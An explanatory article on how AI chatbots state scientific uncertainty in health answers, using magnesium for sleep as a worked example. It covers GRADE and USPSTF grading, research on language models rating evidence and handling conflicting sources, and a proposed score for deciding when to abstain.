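# Stating scientific uncertainty and competing evidence in AI-generated health information for the public

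## What can be uncertain in a health answer

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are now a common source of health information, and many of the questions people ask them have no settled answer. There may be few studies, the studies may disagree, or a health authority may have changed its advice. A good answer then has to convey both what the research suggests and how far the reader can rely on it. Doctors and statisticians worked on this problem long before chatbots existed, but chatbots add a difficulty of their own because they can get the science wrong.

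Many people use AI for health information. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% had done so in the past year. The share was lower in a Pew Research Center survey from October 2025, which used a different question. PBS reported that about 2 in 10 adults in that survey got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with about 85% for health care providers. In NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, the biggest increases were among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older. OpenAI gives a much vaguer figure, saying that "hundreds of millions of people" ask health and wellness questions each week (quoted in Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg,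 *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026).

Nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026). In the May poll, 56% of all adults, and 69% of monthly users, were confident they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false, but the poll did not test whether they could.

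### Does magnesium help people sleep?

Many people take magnesium supplements in the hope of sleeping better. When someone asks a chatbot whether magnesium helps, the answer involves several unknowns.

One is the size of the effect. Mah and Pitre (2021), in *Oral magnesium supplementation for insomnia in older adults*, pooled the trials they could find and estimated that people on magnesium fell asleep about 17 minutes sooner than people on placebo. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fits the data, ran from 7 to 27 minutes. Total sleep rose by 16 minutes, but there the interval stretched from 6 minutes less sleep to 38 minutes more. A larger German trial by Schuster, Cycelskij and colleagues (2025), in *Magnesium Bisglycinate Supplementation in Healthy Adults Reporting Poor Sleep*, gave 155 adults magnesium or placebo for four weeks. On a 28-point insomnia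 scale the magnesium group improved by 3.9 points and the placebo group by 2.3. The difference of 1.6 points had an interval from 0.0 to 3.3, so the true benefit could be modest or close to nothing. (The capsules also contained the amino acid glycine, which may affect sleep itself.)

The quality of the studies is another source of uncertainty. Mah and Pitre found three trials with 151 participants, but the 17-minute figure comes from only two, which had 55 participants in total. None of the three trial teams reported how they randomised participants or kept them from knowing which pill they had. This matters because a confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for flaws in design. Mah and Pitre rated the evidence as low to very low under GRADE, the most widely used scheme for rating certainty of evidence (how likely a finding is to be close to the true effect).

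Studies and experts also disagree. Stadie, Heinzer and Marques-Vidal (2026), in *Magnesium supplements, sleep quality, and nocturnal leg cramps*, followed residents of Lausanne and found no consistent link between magnesium supplements and sleep. That is weaker evidence against magnesium than it looks. The residents chose for themselves whether to take it, and people who sleep badly have more reason to. Adrian Lopresti, a co-author of the German trial, has since led a review of 12 placebo-controlled trials. As Nicolle (2026), in *Magnesium and sleep*, reported, he judges the evidence inconsistent and too weak to support routine use for insomnia, yet thinks magnesium may genuinely help some people. French practitioners are divided too, according to Couturier (2026), in *Prendre du magnésium pour mieux dormir, est-ce vraiment efficace ?*

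Even a reliable average result may not apply to the person asking. A 45-year-old nurse on rotating shifts would have been too young for all three trials in older adults, and the German team excluded rotating-shift workers. That team found larger improvements among people who ate little magnesium-rich food, but the correlation was small and relied on a single unvalidated diet question.

Finally, the chatbot may not have reported the evidence correctly, and its source may already be misleading. The *In the News* page of NCCIH, the US government's centre for research on complementary medicine, describes the Mah and Pitre review as 3 studies with 151 participants that suggested older adults may fall asleep faster. Each part of the description is accurate, but a reader will naturally assume that the finding rests on 151 people, when it rests on 55. A chatbot could repeat the page's wording faithfully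 and give the same false impression. It could also drop the words "older adults", or cite a trial that does not exist.

### Evidence uncertainty and model uncertainty

The unknowns about magnesium fall into two groups. *Evidence uncertainty* is about what research has not yet established. No one has run the trial the nurse needs, and even a flawless chatbot's answer would have to include that fact. Better trials reduce this kind of uncertainty. *Model uncertainty* is doubt about whether this system's answer reports the science correctly. Anyone with the time and some skill can reduce it today by checking the answer against its sources.

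Ordinary wording does not separate uncertainty in the science from uncertainty in the AI system. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "probably". In "magnesium may help you sleep", the hedge could reflect weak trials or the system's poor knowledge of the literature. If the trials are weak, further searching will not settle the matter, and it makes sense to weigh a small possible benefit against cost and side effects. If the system is unreliable, the reader should look elsewhere for the answer. The confusion is worse where the science is firm. Health authorities publish an upper limit for magnesium from supplements, so a "may" in front of that number can only reflect doubt about the system. Many readers will still take it as doubt among scientists.

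A *disclaimer* is a general warning attached to a system or an answer, such as "AI can make mistakes". It concerns only model uncertainty, and because it is the same for every answer, it does not help readers identify the doubtful ones. *Abstention* means declining to answer because the chance of error is too high. It can be a reasonable response to model uncertainty, but it is usually a poor response to evidence uncertainty, since "researchers do not know yet, and here is why" is itself a correct and useful answer.

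### A framework for telling people what is not known

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) gives the most complete account of the choices involved. It covers *epistemic* uncertainty, which concerns things that people do not know but could in principle find out, and distinguishes it from *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance. For example, uncertainty about the average effect of magnesium on sleep is epistemic, while whether a given person sleeps well next Tuesday depends partly on chance.

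The framework follows a message from the people who assess the uncertainty, through those who communicate it, to its effect on an audience. Its core is a description of what the communicator has to convey:

- The *object* is what the uncertainty is about: a fact (is this person short of magnesium?), a number (how many minutes sooner?) or a scientific hypothesis (does magnesium act on sleep at all?).
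- The *source* is the reason for not knowing. The group lists variation between people or measurements, inadequate measurement, limited knowledge of the underlying process, and disagreement among experts.
- The *level* is direct or indirect. Direct uncertainty attaches to the fact, number or hypothesis itself, as a confidence interval does. Indirect uncertainty concerns the quality of the evidence underneath, which is what a GRADE rating expresses.
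- The *magnitude* is how large the uncertainty is, from slight imprecision to near-total ignorance.

An estimate can have high direct uncertainty and low indirect uncertainty, or the reverse. Van der Bles and colleagues give an example from a Cochrane review of immunotherapy after surgery or radiotherapy for cancer. The best estimate was a 6% lower risk of dying over a fixed period, with an interval from 17% lower to 6% higher, so the treatment might not lower the risk. The reviewers still rated the evidence as high quality. The magnesium estimate is the reverse case, because its interval of 7 to 27 minutes is well above zero but the evidence behind it is poor. An answer that gives only the interval makes magnesium look like the better-established treatment.

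Institutions also cause problems when they combine the two levels into one label. The International Agency for Research on Cancer places processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence of a link is similarly strong for both. The category does not indicate how much cancer each one causes, but the public has often read it as if it did.

The remaining choice is the form, which includes whether to use words, numbers or pictures, which medium to use, and how precisely to express the uncertainty. The group arranges expressions of direct uncertainty in nine steps, from most to least precise. The magnesium examples below are invented to show each form, and several would be bad answers.

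| Expression | How it might look for magnesium |
|---|---|
| Full probability distribution | A curve showing how plausible each number of minutes is |
| Summary of a distribution | "17 minutes sooner (95% confidence interval 7 to 27)" |
| Rounded figure or range | "Somewhere between 5 and 30 minutes sooner" |
| Predefined category | "Likely", on a scale that fixes the word at 66–100% |
| Qualifying words | "Probably a little sooner" |
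| List of possibilities | "The benefit came from the magnesium, the glycine or both" |
| Mention that uncertainty exists | "We cannot be sure that it works" |
| No mention | "You will fall asleep 17 minutes sooner" |
| Explicit denial | "There is no doubt that it works" |

The framework was built for human communicators and has no separate category for model uncertainty. The closest it comes is distinguishing the people who assess uncertainty from the people who communicate it. The group illustrates this with the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. Intelligence analysts had attached warnings about the limits of their sources, but the public version left those warnings out or did not make them clear enough, so readers did not know how weak the evidence was. A chatbot is also an intermediary, passing information from researchers to the public.

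### How a chatbot composes an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text until it predicts the next token well. They then train it further by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly, which makes it sound like a helpful adviser. Information about magnesium is spread across billions of numerical settings in the model, without a list of the studies behind it. A claim that appears on thousands of shopping pages can influence the model more than a careful review that appears once.

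The model writes an answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one. These probabilities apply to wording, so "sleep" may be very probable after "magnesium helps you" because people write that so often, whatever the trials found. The probabilities hold some information about whether the model is right, but readers don't automatically see it. Researchers work on *calibration*, the agreement between how confident a model's statements are and how often they are correct.

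Many chatbots use *retrieval*. When a user asks a question, the system typically turns it into search queries, collects passages from the results and gives them to the model, which writes an answer with links. Retrieval brings in research newer than the training data and lets readers check the sources, but it does not ensure that the passages are good or include the part that matters. For example, in the conclusion of their abstract, Mah and Pitre call the literature "substandard" for well-informed recommendations. In the next sentence, they suggest that trial evidence "may support" magnesium for insomnia symptoms, given how cheap and available it is. A chatbot could base its answer on either sentence and link to the same paper, leaving two users with opposite impressions.

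In all of these cases, readers cannot judge the uncertainty from how fluent the answer is. A person who half remembers a study tends to slow down or grope for the number, whereas a model writes equally smooth sentences about a finding from 55 people and one from 50,000. It can state the strength of the evidence if its training or the retrieved pages supply it, but smooth prose does not show whether it has done so correctly. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) lists, among the documented risks of these systems, a confident tone that does not always match their accuracy.

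Readers fall back on other, less reliable cues. Landrum and colleagues showed 1,502 US adults scripted health advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants judged intuitive advice more credible than accurate advice that ran against common expectations, and the gap was wider for chest pain than for diet. Because the scripts were fixed, the experiment does not show how people behave in their own conversations, but it does suggest that readers will seldom question a wrong answer that fits common sense.

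### Two ways to get it wrong

The more familiar error is unwarranted confidence, an answer that hides weak evidence. An invented example:

> Yes. Magnesium calms your nervous system and helps you fall asleep about 17 minutes faster. Take it an hour before bed.

The number is real, which makes the answer more persuasive but not more reliable. The reader can't tell that the number comes from two small trials in older adults, or that Mah and Pitre describe the biological mechanism as not well understood.

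Unhelpful hedging is harder to spot, because each statement in the answer can be defended:

> Magnesium may help some people sleep, but the research is mixed. It's a good idea to speak to your doctor before making any changes.

The user cannot tell from this answer whether the possible benefit is ten minutes or two hours, whether "may" reflects uncertainty in the trials or in the AI system, or what the risks are. The risks are partly known. In the German trial, people on magnesium reported fewer side effects than people on placebo, but NCCIH warns that high supplement doses can cause diarrhoea and that extremely high intakes can stop the heart. The Cleveland Clinic's *Does Magnesium Help You Sleep Better?* (2026) at least gives readers a next step, suggesting that proven sleep habits may be a better place to start.

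The same hedges do more harm where the science is settled. "Smoking may be linked to lung cancer in some people, though research continues" makes a settled question seem unresolved. It comes close to false balance, which presents two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. A developer who simply trains a model to hedge more will therefore improve its answers about magnesium but make those about smoking worse. To avoid both errors, the model must match its hedging to the evidence behind each claim, which requires some way of rating that evidence.

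## Rating how strong the evidence is

A chatbot can only report how certain a finding is if a person or system has assessed that certainty. The magnesium ratings use a scheme called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Teams that write clinical guidelines and systematic reviews (studies that gather and assess all the research on one question) use it to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Each rating covers all the evidence on one outcome, so a treatment can have several ratings. For example, a drug could have high-certainty evidence that it lowers blood pressure and low-certainty evidence that it prevents strokes.

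### How GRADE works

The starting level depends on the type of study. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high because assigning people to a treatment or a comparison by chance makes the groups similar in everything except the treatment. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts evidence from observational studies at low. In these studies, patients or their doctors choose the treatment, so the groups may differ in ways that statistical adjustment cannot remove.

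Raters then look for reasons to lower the level, usually by one step for each serious problem. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five:

- *Risk of bias* means flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies. Participants may have known which treatment they were getting, for example, or many may have dropped out.
- *Imprecision* means too little data to pin down the size of the effect. Raters may take off a level when an estimate comes from only one or two small studies, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*
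- *Inconsistency* means that the studies give different answers. Raters check how close the estimates are and whether their confidence intervals overlap.
- *Indirectness* means that the studies looked at different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in the question.
- *Publication bias* means that studies with disappointing results may never have appeared in print. A set of small trials paid for by industry should raise suspicion.

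Three things can also raise the level, mainly for observational studies. The effect may be very large, it may grow with the dose, or the remaining differences between the groups may make it look smaller than it is, as when the sicker patients got the treatment and still did better. These reasons matter for questions that no one could ethically settle with a trial. Researchers cannot assign people to smoke for decades, but the link between smoking and lung cancer is large, and the risk rises with the number of cigarettes smoked.

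Side effects can be an exception to the low starting level. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, with no comparison group. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 went to hospital with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. Both events are so rare in people who have not had the procedure that the study still gives high-certainty evidence.

Much of the rating depends on judgement, especially for risk of bias. For example, knowing who got which treatment can easily affect how people report their sleep, but not whether a researcher counts a patient as dead. Review teams also set different thresholds for calling a study high-risk. Guyatt and colleagues cite one team that required a single serious flaw, another that required two of seven possible flaws and a third that required three of eight. They consider a threshold of one or two flaws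 reasonable and anything higher questionable, but they doubt that anyone will ever find the correct number, because no one knows how often a risk of bias leads to an actual bias.

The final levels describe how far to trust the estimated effect. At high certainty, raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and at moderate certainty they are fairly confident. At low certainty, the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, and at very low certainty it probably is. Guideline writers have standard phrases for each level. Readers can easily mistake "low certainty" for "small effect" or "probably doesn't work", but the true effect could be larger or smaller than a low-certainty estimate.

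### Rating the magnesium finding

Mah and Pitre published their reasons for each rating, so it is possible to follow their 17-minute estimate through the whole process.

| Step | What the raters had | Level after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Two randomised trials | High |
| Risk of bias | Serious concerns, especially about randomisation | Moderate |
| Imprecision | 55 people and a wide confidence interval | Low |
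| Inconsistency | No deduction | Low |
| Indirectness | No deduction: the trials measured time to fall asleep in older adults | Low |
| Publication bias | No deduction: too few trials for the usual check | Low |
| Reasons to raise | None applied | Low |

A stricter team might have taken off two levels for a sample of 55 and rated the evidence very low. Mah and Pitre did rate the evidence on deep sleep very low. It came from a single trial with 12 people, and they took off another level for indirectness because more deep sleep does not necessarily mean less insomnia.

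The largest trial Mah and Pitre reviewed showed no benefit from magnesium. It measured sleep quality with a questionnaire in 96 people, and scores improved by 4.1 points on placebo and 3.4 on magnesium. Mah and Pitre rated that evidence low as well. A chatbot that reports only the 17-minute result, even with the correct rating, leaves out this equally certain one.

The rating also depends on who is asking. Someone rating the same evidence for the 45-year-old nurse would have good reason to lower the rating one level for indirectness, to very low. Besides the age difference, one of the two trials behind the 17-minute figure excluded shift workers.

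### The Task Force's letter grades

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of experts that advises on screening and other preventive care, uses letters instead. They have practical consequences in the United States, where private insurers must cover services graded A or B without charging a copay, as the Association of Health Care Journalists explains. The letters look like a scale from strong to weak evidence, but each one combines how certain the panel is with how much good the service does after subtracting its harms. USPSTF's *Grade Definitions* gives these meanings:

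| Grade | What the panel concluded | Certainty required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Substantial net benefit | High |
| B | Moderate net benefit, or moderate to substantial | High, or moderate for the wider range |
| C | Small net benefit, so offer it selectively | At least moderate |
| D | No net benefit, or more harm than good | Moderate or high |
| I | Cannot determine the balance | Evidence is insufficient |

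A D therefore rests on better evidence than an I. The panel gives a D when it has enough evidence to advise against a service, and an I when the studies are missing, poor or contradictory, in which case it makes no recommendation either way. USPSTF's *Insufficient Evidence (I) Statements*, a list from 2020, includes screening for scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, at ages 10 to 18. If a parent asks about it and a chatbot answers that experts do not recommend screening, the parent will probably think the panel advises against it. The accurate answer is that the panel could not tell whether screening does more good than harm.

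The meaning of C has also changed. In 1998 it meant no recommendation for or against routine use, in 2007 a recommendation against routine use, and since 2012 it has meant offering the service to selected patients. A chatbot that finds a C on an old page therefore has to check when the panel voted.

### Copying a published rating

The simplest way for a chatbot to rate evidence is to use a rating from a published review or guideline. Trained people will have read the studies, and the user can follow a link to their reasons. Many questions have no published rating, though, and when one exists, the chatbot has to check that it covers the outcome and the kind of person the user is asking about.

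The rating may also be out of date. Mah and Pitre searched for trials up to October 2020, so their rating leaves out a 155-person trial that Schuster and colleagues published in 2025, which is larger than all three of their trials combined. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* gives an idea of how common this problem may be. In two days, an AI workflow called otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation known for rigorous systematic reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. The new analyses produced statistically significant findings in two reviews and removed significance in another.

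A chatbot sometimes has several reviews to choose from. *Examining the Effects of Supplemental Magnesium on Self-Reported Anxiety and Sleep Quality* counted five generally positive results among eight sleep studies, two of which were pilot studies where participants knew they were taking magnesium. A chatbot that picked this review could say most studies found a benefit. If it picked Mah and Pitre, it would say the evidence is weak. Both statements are accurate, but only the GRADE rating shows the user how much to trust the positive results.

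Human raters do not always agree either. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a review that used GRADE, reports agreement scores of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for three pairs of its raters, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A published rating is still a better source than an unexplained guess, but another competent team might have rated the same evidence one level higher or lower.

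### Can a model state a grade by itself?

The alternative is for the model to judge the evidence. The quickest way is to show it a medical claim and ask how strong the supporting evidence is, which Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*. The study collected 45,134 claims from public sources, 20,611 of which had an evidence grade. It covered 22 general, medical and reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). All were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

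The models did no better than guessing when asked to rate evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The median model was right 22% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and eight worked examples did not help. Without examples, six models failed to give usable answers, either because they ignored the format or because they gave nearly every claim the same grade. The other models' grades had almost no correlation with those in the dataset.

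Tayebi Arasteh also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a sentence. A simple statistical program can learn to predict a property of the sentence, here the claim's grade, from these numbers. The study measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen claim with a particular grade than to a randomly chosen claim without it. An AUROC of 50% is no better than a coin toss, and 100% is perfect. Averaged over the four grades, the median model reached 71.8%. The activations therefore contained some information about the grade that the models did not state.

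The study's own checks suggest that the activation-based program was mostly picking up vocabulary that happened to go with certain grades in this collection. Its results therefore don't establish that the models hold information about the strength of evidence that their answers leave out. A program that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim, without a language model, did better than the activation-based one, scoring 78.9%, and adding the activations to it made the result worse. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the activation-based program on two grading systems and tested it on a third, its score fell to 52%, close to chance.

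The grades also have problems. For 19,870 of the 20,611 claims, the grade came from ranking single trials by an automatic risk-of-bias score, so no human had rated them with GRADE. For the small number of Task Force recommendations, the study counted both D and I as "very low", although a D requires at least moderate certainty. A better baseline for the accuracy figures is a program that always answers "low". It would have scored 49%, because nearly half of the test claims had that grade, while the activation-based program scored 47%.

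The test was also harder than a human rater's job, because the models saw one sentence and none of the studies behind it. It is good evidence against asking a small open model for a grade and publishing the answer, but much weaker evidence about what a model could do after reading the trials.

### Can a model judge the studies when it has them?

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, such as whether a procedure prevents more strokes than medication does. The models were given the abstracts or full texts that the reviewers had relied on. They had to choose one of five answers: the outcome was higher, lower or no different, the effect was uncertain, or there was not enough data. DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers 62% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched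 them 60% of the time.

The models matched the reviewers more often when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. They did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to pick a definite answer that looked plausible. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, read alone, supported the review's conclusion, but only 41% of the time when none did. This second case can arise when reviewers combine several inconclusive trials or discount weak ones. The pattern remained when Polzak and colleagues told the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence before answering. Extra training on medical text did not help and usually made the results worse.

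Some of the gap may come from how the test was set up. Only 114 of the 329 articles were available in full, and abstracts often leave out the details of randomisation and blinding that a GRADE rater needs. The original reviewers also relied partly on judgement to separate "no difference" from "uncertain effect". Still, the errors tended towards unwarranted confidence, which is more worrying than excess caution for someone asking about a treatment with weak evidence.

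In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, would flag absurd evidence. They took 203 of the same questions and replaced the real treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas or heroin.

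The models were more likely to say that the effect was uncertain when they did not have the altered trials. With the trials, they mostly answered as if the treatment were real. One model suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Instructions to be sceptical helped only a little. In every model, the share of "uncertain" answers was on average less than 13 percentage points higher for the fake treatments than for the original ones. Even an explicit warning that the evidence looked implausible or dangerous did not solve the problem in two smaller models.

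The questions were about what the supplied studies showed, so a model could reasonably have treated them as reading comprehension, and answering "higher" is not quite the same as recommending heroin. But a chatbot that uses retrieval is in a similar position. If it weights a badly run trial the same as a good one, it will state the trial's conclusion too confidently and have little basis for choosing between web pages that contradict each other.

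### What is known about newer models

None of these three tests included the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Tayebi Arasteh tested no closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. The models that did best in Polzak and colleagues' test are now several generations old, and Mo and colleagues used the smaller versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5.

Larger models seem to be better at parts of the job. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to experts when judging papers on microbes and cancer. Smaller versions sometimes misinterpreted technical terms, and GPT-5 Nano gave papers lower ratings as a result. That was a narrow field, though, and appraising one paper is only part of a GRADE rating, which also depends on whether the studies agree and whether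 they fit the question.

Results on broader medical questions are less encouraging. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro met few of the criteria for matching claims to evidence. The physicians who checked the grading agreed with each other least about whether an answer had applied the evidence properly, and such disagreement limits how precisely a benchmark can measure this.

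Researchers could rerun the older tests on current models, since Polzak and colleagues published their questions. But a high score could be misleading, because the Cochrane reviews are public and the answers may be in a newer model's training data. A better test would use reviews published after the model's training ended and ask for the conclusion, the GRADE level and the reasons for that level.

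Until someone has done that, a chatbot should look for a published rating first and give its date and the population it covers. If it has to judge the evidence itself, it should say so and list the reasons, such as "two small trials, both in older adults", which a user can check more easily than the word "low" alone. For magnesium, it could say that in 2021 reviewers rated the evidence for its effect on falling asleep as low, and that a larger trial has since found a small average improvement in insomnia scores.

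## Handling sources that contradict each other

When someone asks a chatbot whether magnesium helps people sleep, a search can return a supplement shop's page claiming that it does, a review describing the evidence as weak and a survey that found no link. The chatbot has to write one answer from these conflicting pages. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which 25% of general-knowledge questions brought back contradictory evidence, even when the question was clear.

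### What happens inside the system

Retrieval puts the pages into the model's prompt one after another. Unless the developer has added a separate step, nothing compares the pages, checks their quality and chooses between them. What the model learned in training may also agree with one page and not the other. The answer can therefore depend on things unrelated to the evidence, such as which page came first.

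Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, collected 5,781 sets of conflicting documents, some of them medical, and examined the activations of two open models processing these documents. A simple statistical program could usually detect conflicts from the activations, with an AUROC above 85% for most types of conflict. The models therefore seem to represent the disagreement internally, although GPT-5 wrote some of the conflicting passages and the program may partly have detected GPT-5's style.

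Even when the models registered a conflict, they did not weigh the documents evenly. Yang and colleagues compared the activations for all the documents together with those for each document alone. Throughout the model, the combined activations were more similar to those for the first document. The answers also favoured the first document. To estimate each document's influence, the team measured how much more likely an answer became when the document was in the prompt. In one task, where about three documents described different things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the influence on Llama-3.1-8B's summaries. The effect was weaker in other tasks, but it appeared in all seven models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

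### The same two pages in a different order

The most direct test on health questions uses *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 920 items. Each item has a yes/no question, such as "Can coffee help you lose weight?", and two web pages that give opposite answers. The "correct" page is the one whose conclusion matches the scientific evidence, but it may still be a poor source. For the coffee question, the "correct" page says that green coffee is "known to be useful for weight loss".

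Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, put these questions to six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered every question under five conditions:

| Pages in the prompt | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.824 |
| Correct page only | 0.916 |
| Incorrect page only | 0.425 |
| Both, correct page first | 0.825 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 0.714 |

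The models did no better with both pages than with none, even when the correct page came first. When the incorrect page came first, they did 11 points worse. The answer to 73.5% of the items is "no", so always answering "no" would have beaten the average model when the incorrect page came first.

The individual models differed a good deal:

| Model | Accuracy, correct page first | Accuracy, incorrect page first | Answers that flipped |
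|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.705 | 0.615 | 25.1% |
| Meditron3-8B | 0.785 | 0.713 | 16.5% |
| Phi-4 | 0.847 | 0.653 | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.866 | 0.729 | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.911 | 0.759 | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.836 | 0.815 | 11.4% |

Accuracy alone understates how unstable the answers were. When the order of the pages changed, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell by only 2 points, but 11.4% of its answers flipped. About 7% went from right to wrong and nearly 5% from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy score. Someone who got one of the flipped answers would have received the opposite advice if the search engine had listed the pages differently.

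The size of the effect of page order depends on the set-up. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Meditron3-8B was about 80% accurate in both orders, but Han and colleagues found a 7-point gap for the same model on the same items. Two other models in the earlier tests did better when the correct page came second. The 920 items come from only 81 distinct questions, so a few topics could strongly influence the averages.

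Page order affects larger models too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 94.5% when the correct page came first and 81.1% when it came second. More recent models seem less affected by position on a related task. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed one page containing the answer at different positions among 19 irrelevant ones. GPT-5.2's accuracy on English questions varied by only 2.1 points with the page's position. Reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, made the results of two DeepSeek models even more consistent across positions.

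Reasoning may also help models choose between two pages that disagree, which is harder than finding the one useful page. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which a DeepSeek model did better with reasoning switched on. In 38% of them, they attributed the difference to the non-reasoning version failing to reconcile conflicting documents. Han and colleagues switched reasoning off in the two models that used it by default, because the study needed an immediate yes or no. None of these studies gave a current reasoning model the same two opposed health pages in both orders, so it is unclear how large the problem is in the best chatbots.

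### Confidence can follow the dominant page

If a model's confidence reflected the state of the evidence, it would fall when a second page contradicted the first. Han and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". For example, a model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1 would be answering "yes" with a confidence of 0.9.

When Han and colleagues added an incorrect page to a correct one, the models' confidence fell on average. But when they added a correct page ahead of an incorrect one, four of the six models became slightly more confident, even though the evidence had gone from one-sided to contradictory. They conclude that confidence often depends on which page dominates the answer. Some of the increase may be reasonable, since a model that learned the right answer in training has grounds for more confidence when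 a page confirms it.

That explanation does not cover cases like "Can exercise lower cholesterol?" With the correct page first, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with a confidence that rounds to 1.000. With the same pages reversed, it answered "no", also at 1.000. The two pages hardly disagree. One says workouts raise protective HDL cholesterol and lower triglycerides, a different fat in the blood. The other says exercise strengthens the heart but doesn't directly lower cholesterol. A chatbot writing in full sentences could have explained both points, but the yes/no format didn't allow it.

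The models' confidence was least useful when they had only the incorrect page, which is when users would need it most. In that case, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was eight times as large as with only the correct page.

### A score for deciding when to abstain

Because confidence alone was a poor guide, Han and colleagues combined it with a separate estimate of risk:

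s = (1 − α)c − αr

- *s* is the score. The system answers the questions with the highest scores and abstains on the rest.
- *c* is the model's confidence, which runs from 0.5 to 1 for a yes/no question.
- *r* is the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer is confidently wrong, meaning wrong with a confidence above 0.7.
- *α* sets how much weight the risk estimate gets. At 0 the score is just the confidence, and at 1 only the risk counts. The main experiments used 0.5.

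Han and colleagues estimate the risk with a small statistical model, the detector, which they trained on questions where they knew whether the language model had answered correctly. The detector uses the confidence figures and numerical summaries of the question and the pages.

In an invented example with α at 0.5, answer A has a confidence of 0.95 and a detector risk of 0.60, so its score is 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.175. Answer B has a confidence of 0.80 and a risk of 0.10, so its score is 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35. A system that relied on confidence would choose answer A over answer B. With the combined score and a cut-off of 0.25, it would give answer B and abstain on A.

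The researchers chose cut-offs so that 75%, 50% or 25% of questions would be answered, then tested them on held-out questions. When both pages were shown with the incorrect one first, the answers given were more accurate than under a confidence-only rule by 3.6, 10.4 and 14.4 percentage points respectively. When only the incorrect page was shown, the gains were 7.2, 20.4 and 33.4 points.

The largest gains call for caution because the models did not always answer the same share of questions under the two methods. At the 25% setting with the incorrect page first, they answered 25% of questions using the combined score and got 94% of those right. Using the confidence-only rule, they answered 40% and got 80% right. Two Qwen models account for the mismatch, probably because many of their answers had nearly identical, very high confidence, so no cut-off could separate them. In the other four models,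 which answered nearly equal shares under both methods, the gain ranged from 2.5 to 19 points. These figures also rest on only about 45 answers per model.

A more serious limitation is that Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each condition. The detector for "both pages, incorrect first" was trained only on prompts in that arrangement, but a working chatbot has no way to identify which page is wrong and so could not select the right detector. Another detector, trained on drops in confidence relative to the correct-page condition, was worse at spotting errors than confidence alone. The 81 questions recur across the 920 items, so the detector may also have learned which questions a model tends to get wrong, which would not help with a new question. The score shows that confidence leaves out useful information about risk, but a chatbot could not use these detectors in their current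 form.

### The wording of the question

The user's wording can change the AI's conclusion even when the pages and their order stay the same. Someone who hopes magnesium works might ask "Does magnesium work for insomnia?", while a sceptic might ask "Does magnesium not work for insomnia?" Both should get the same conclusion because the evidence is the same.

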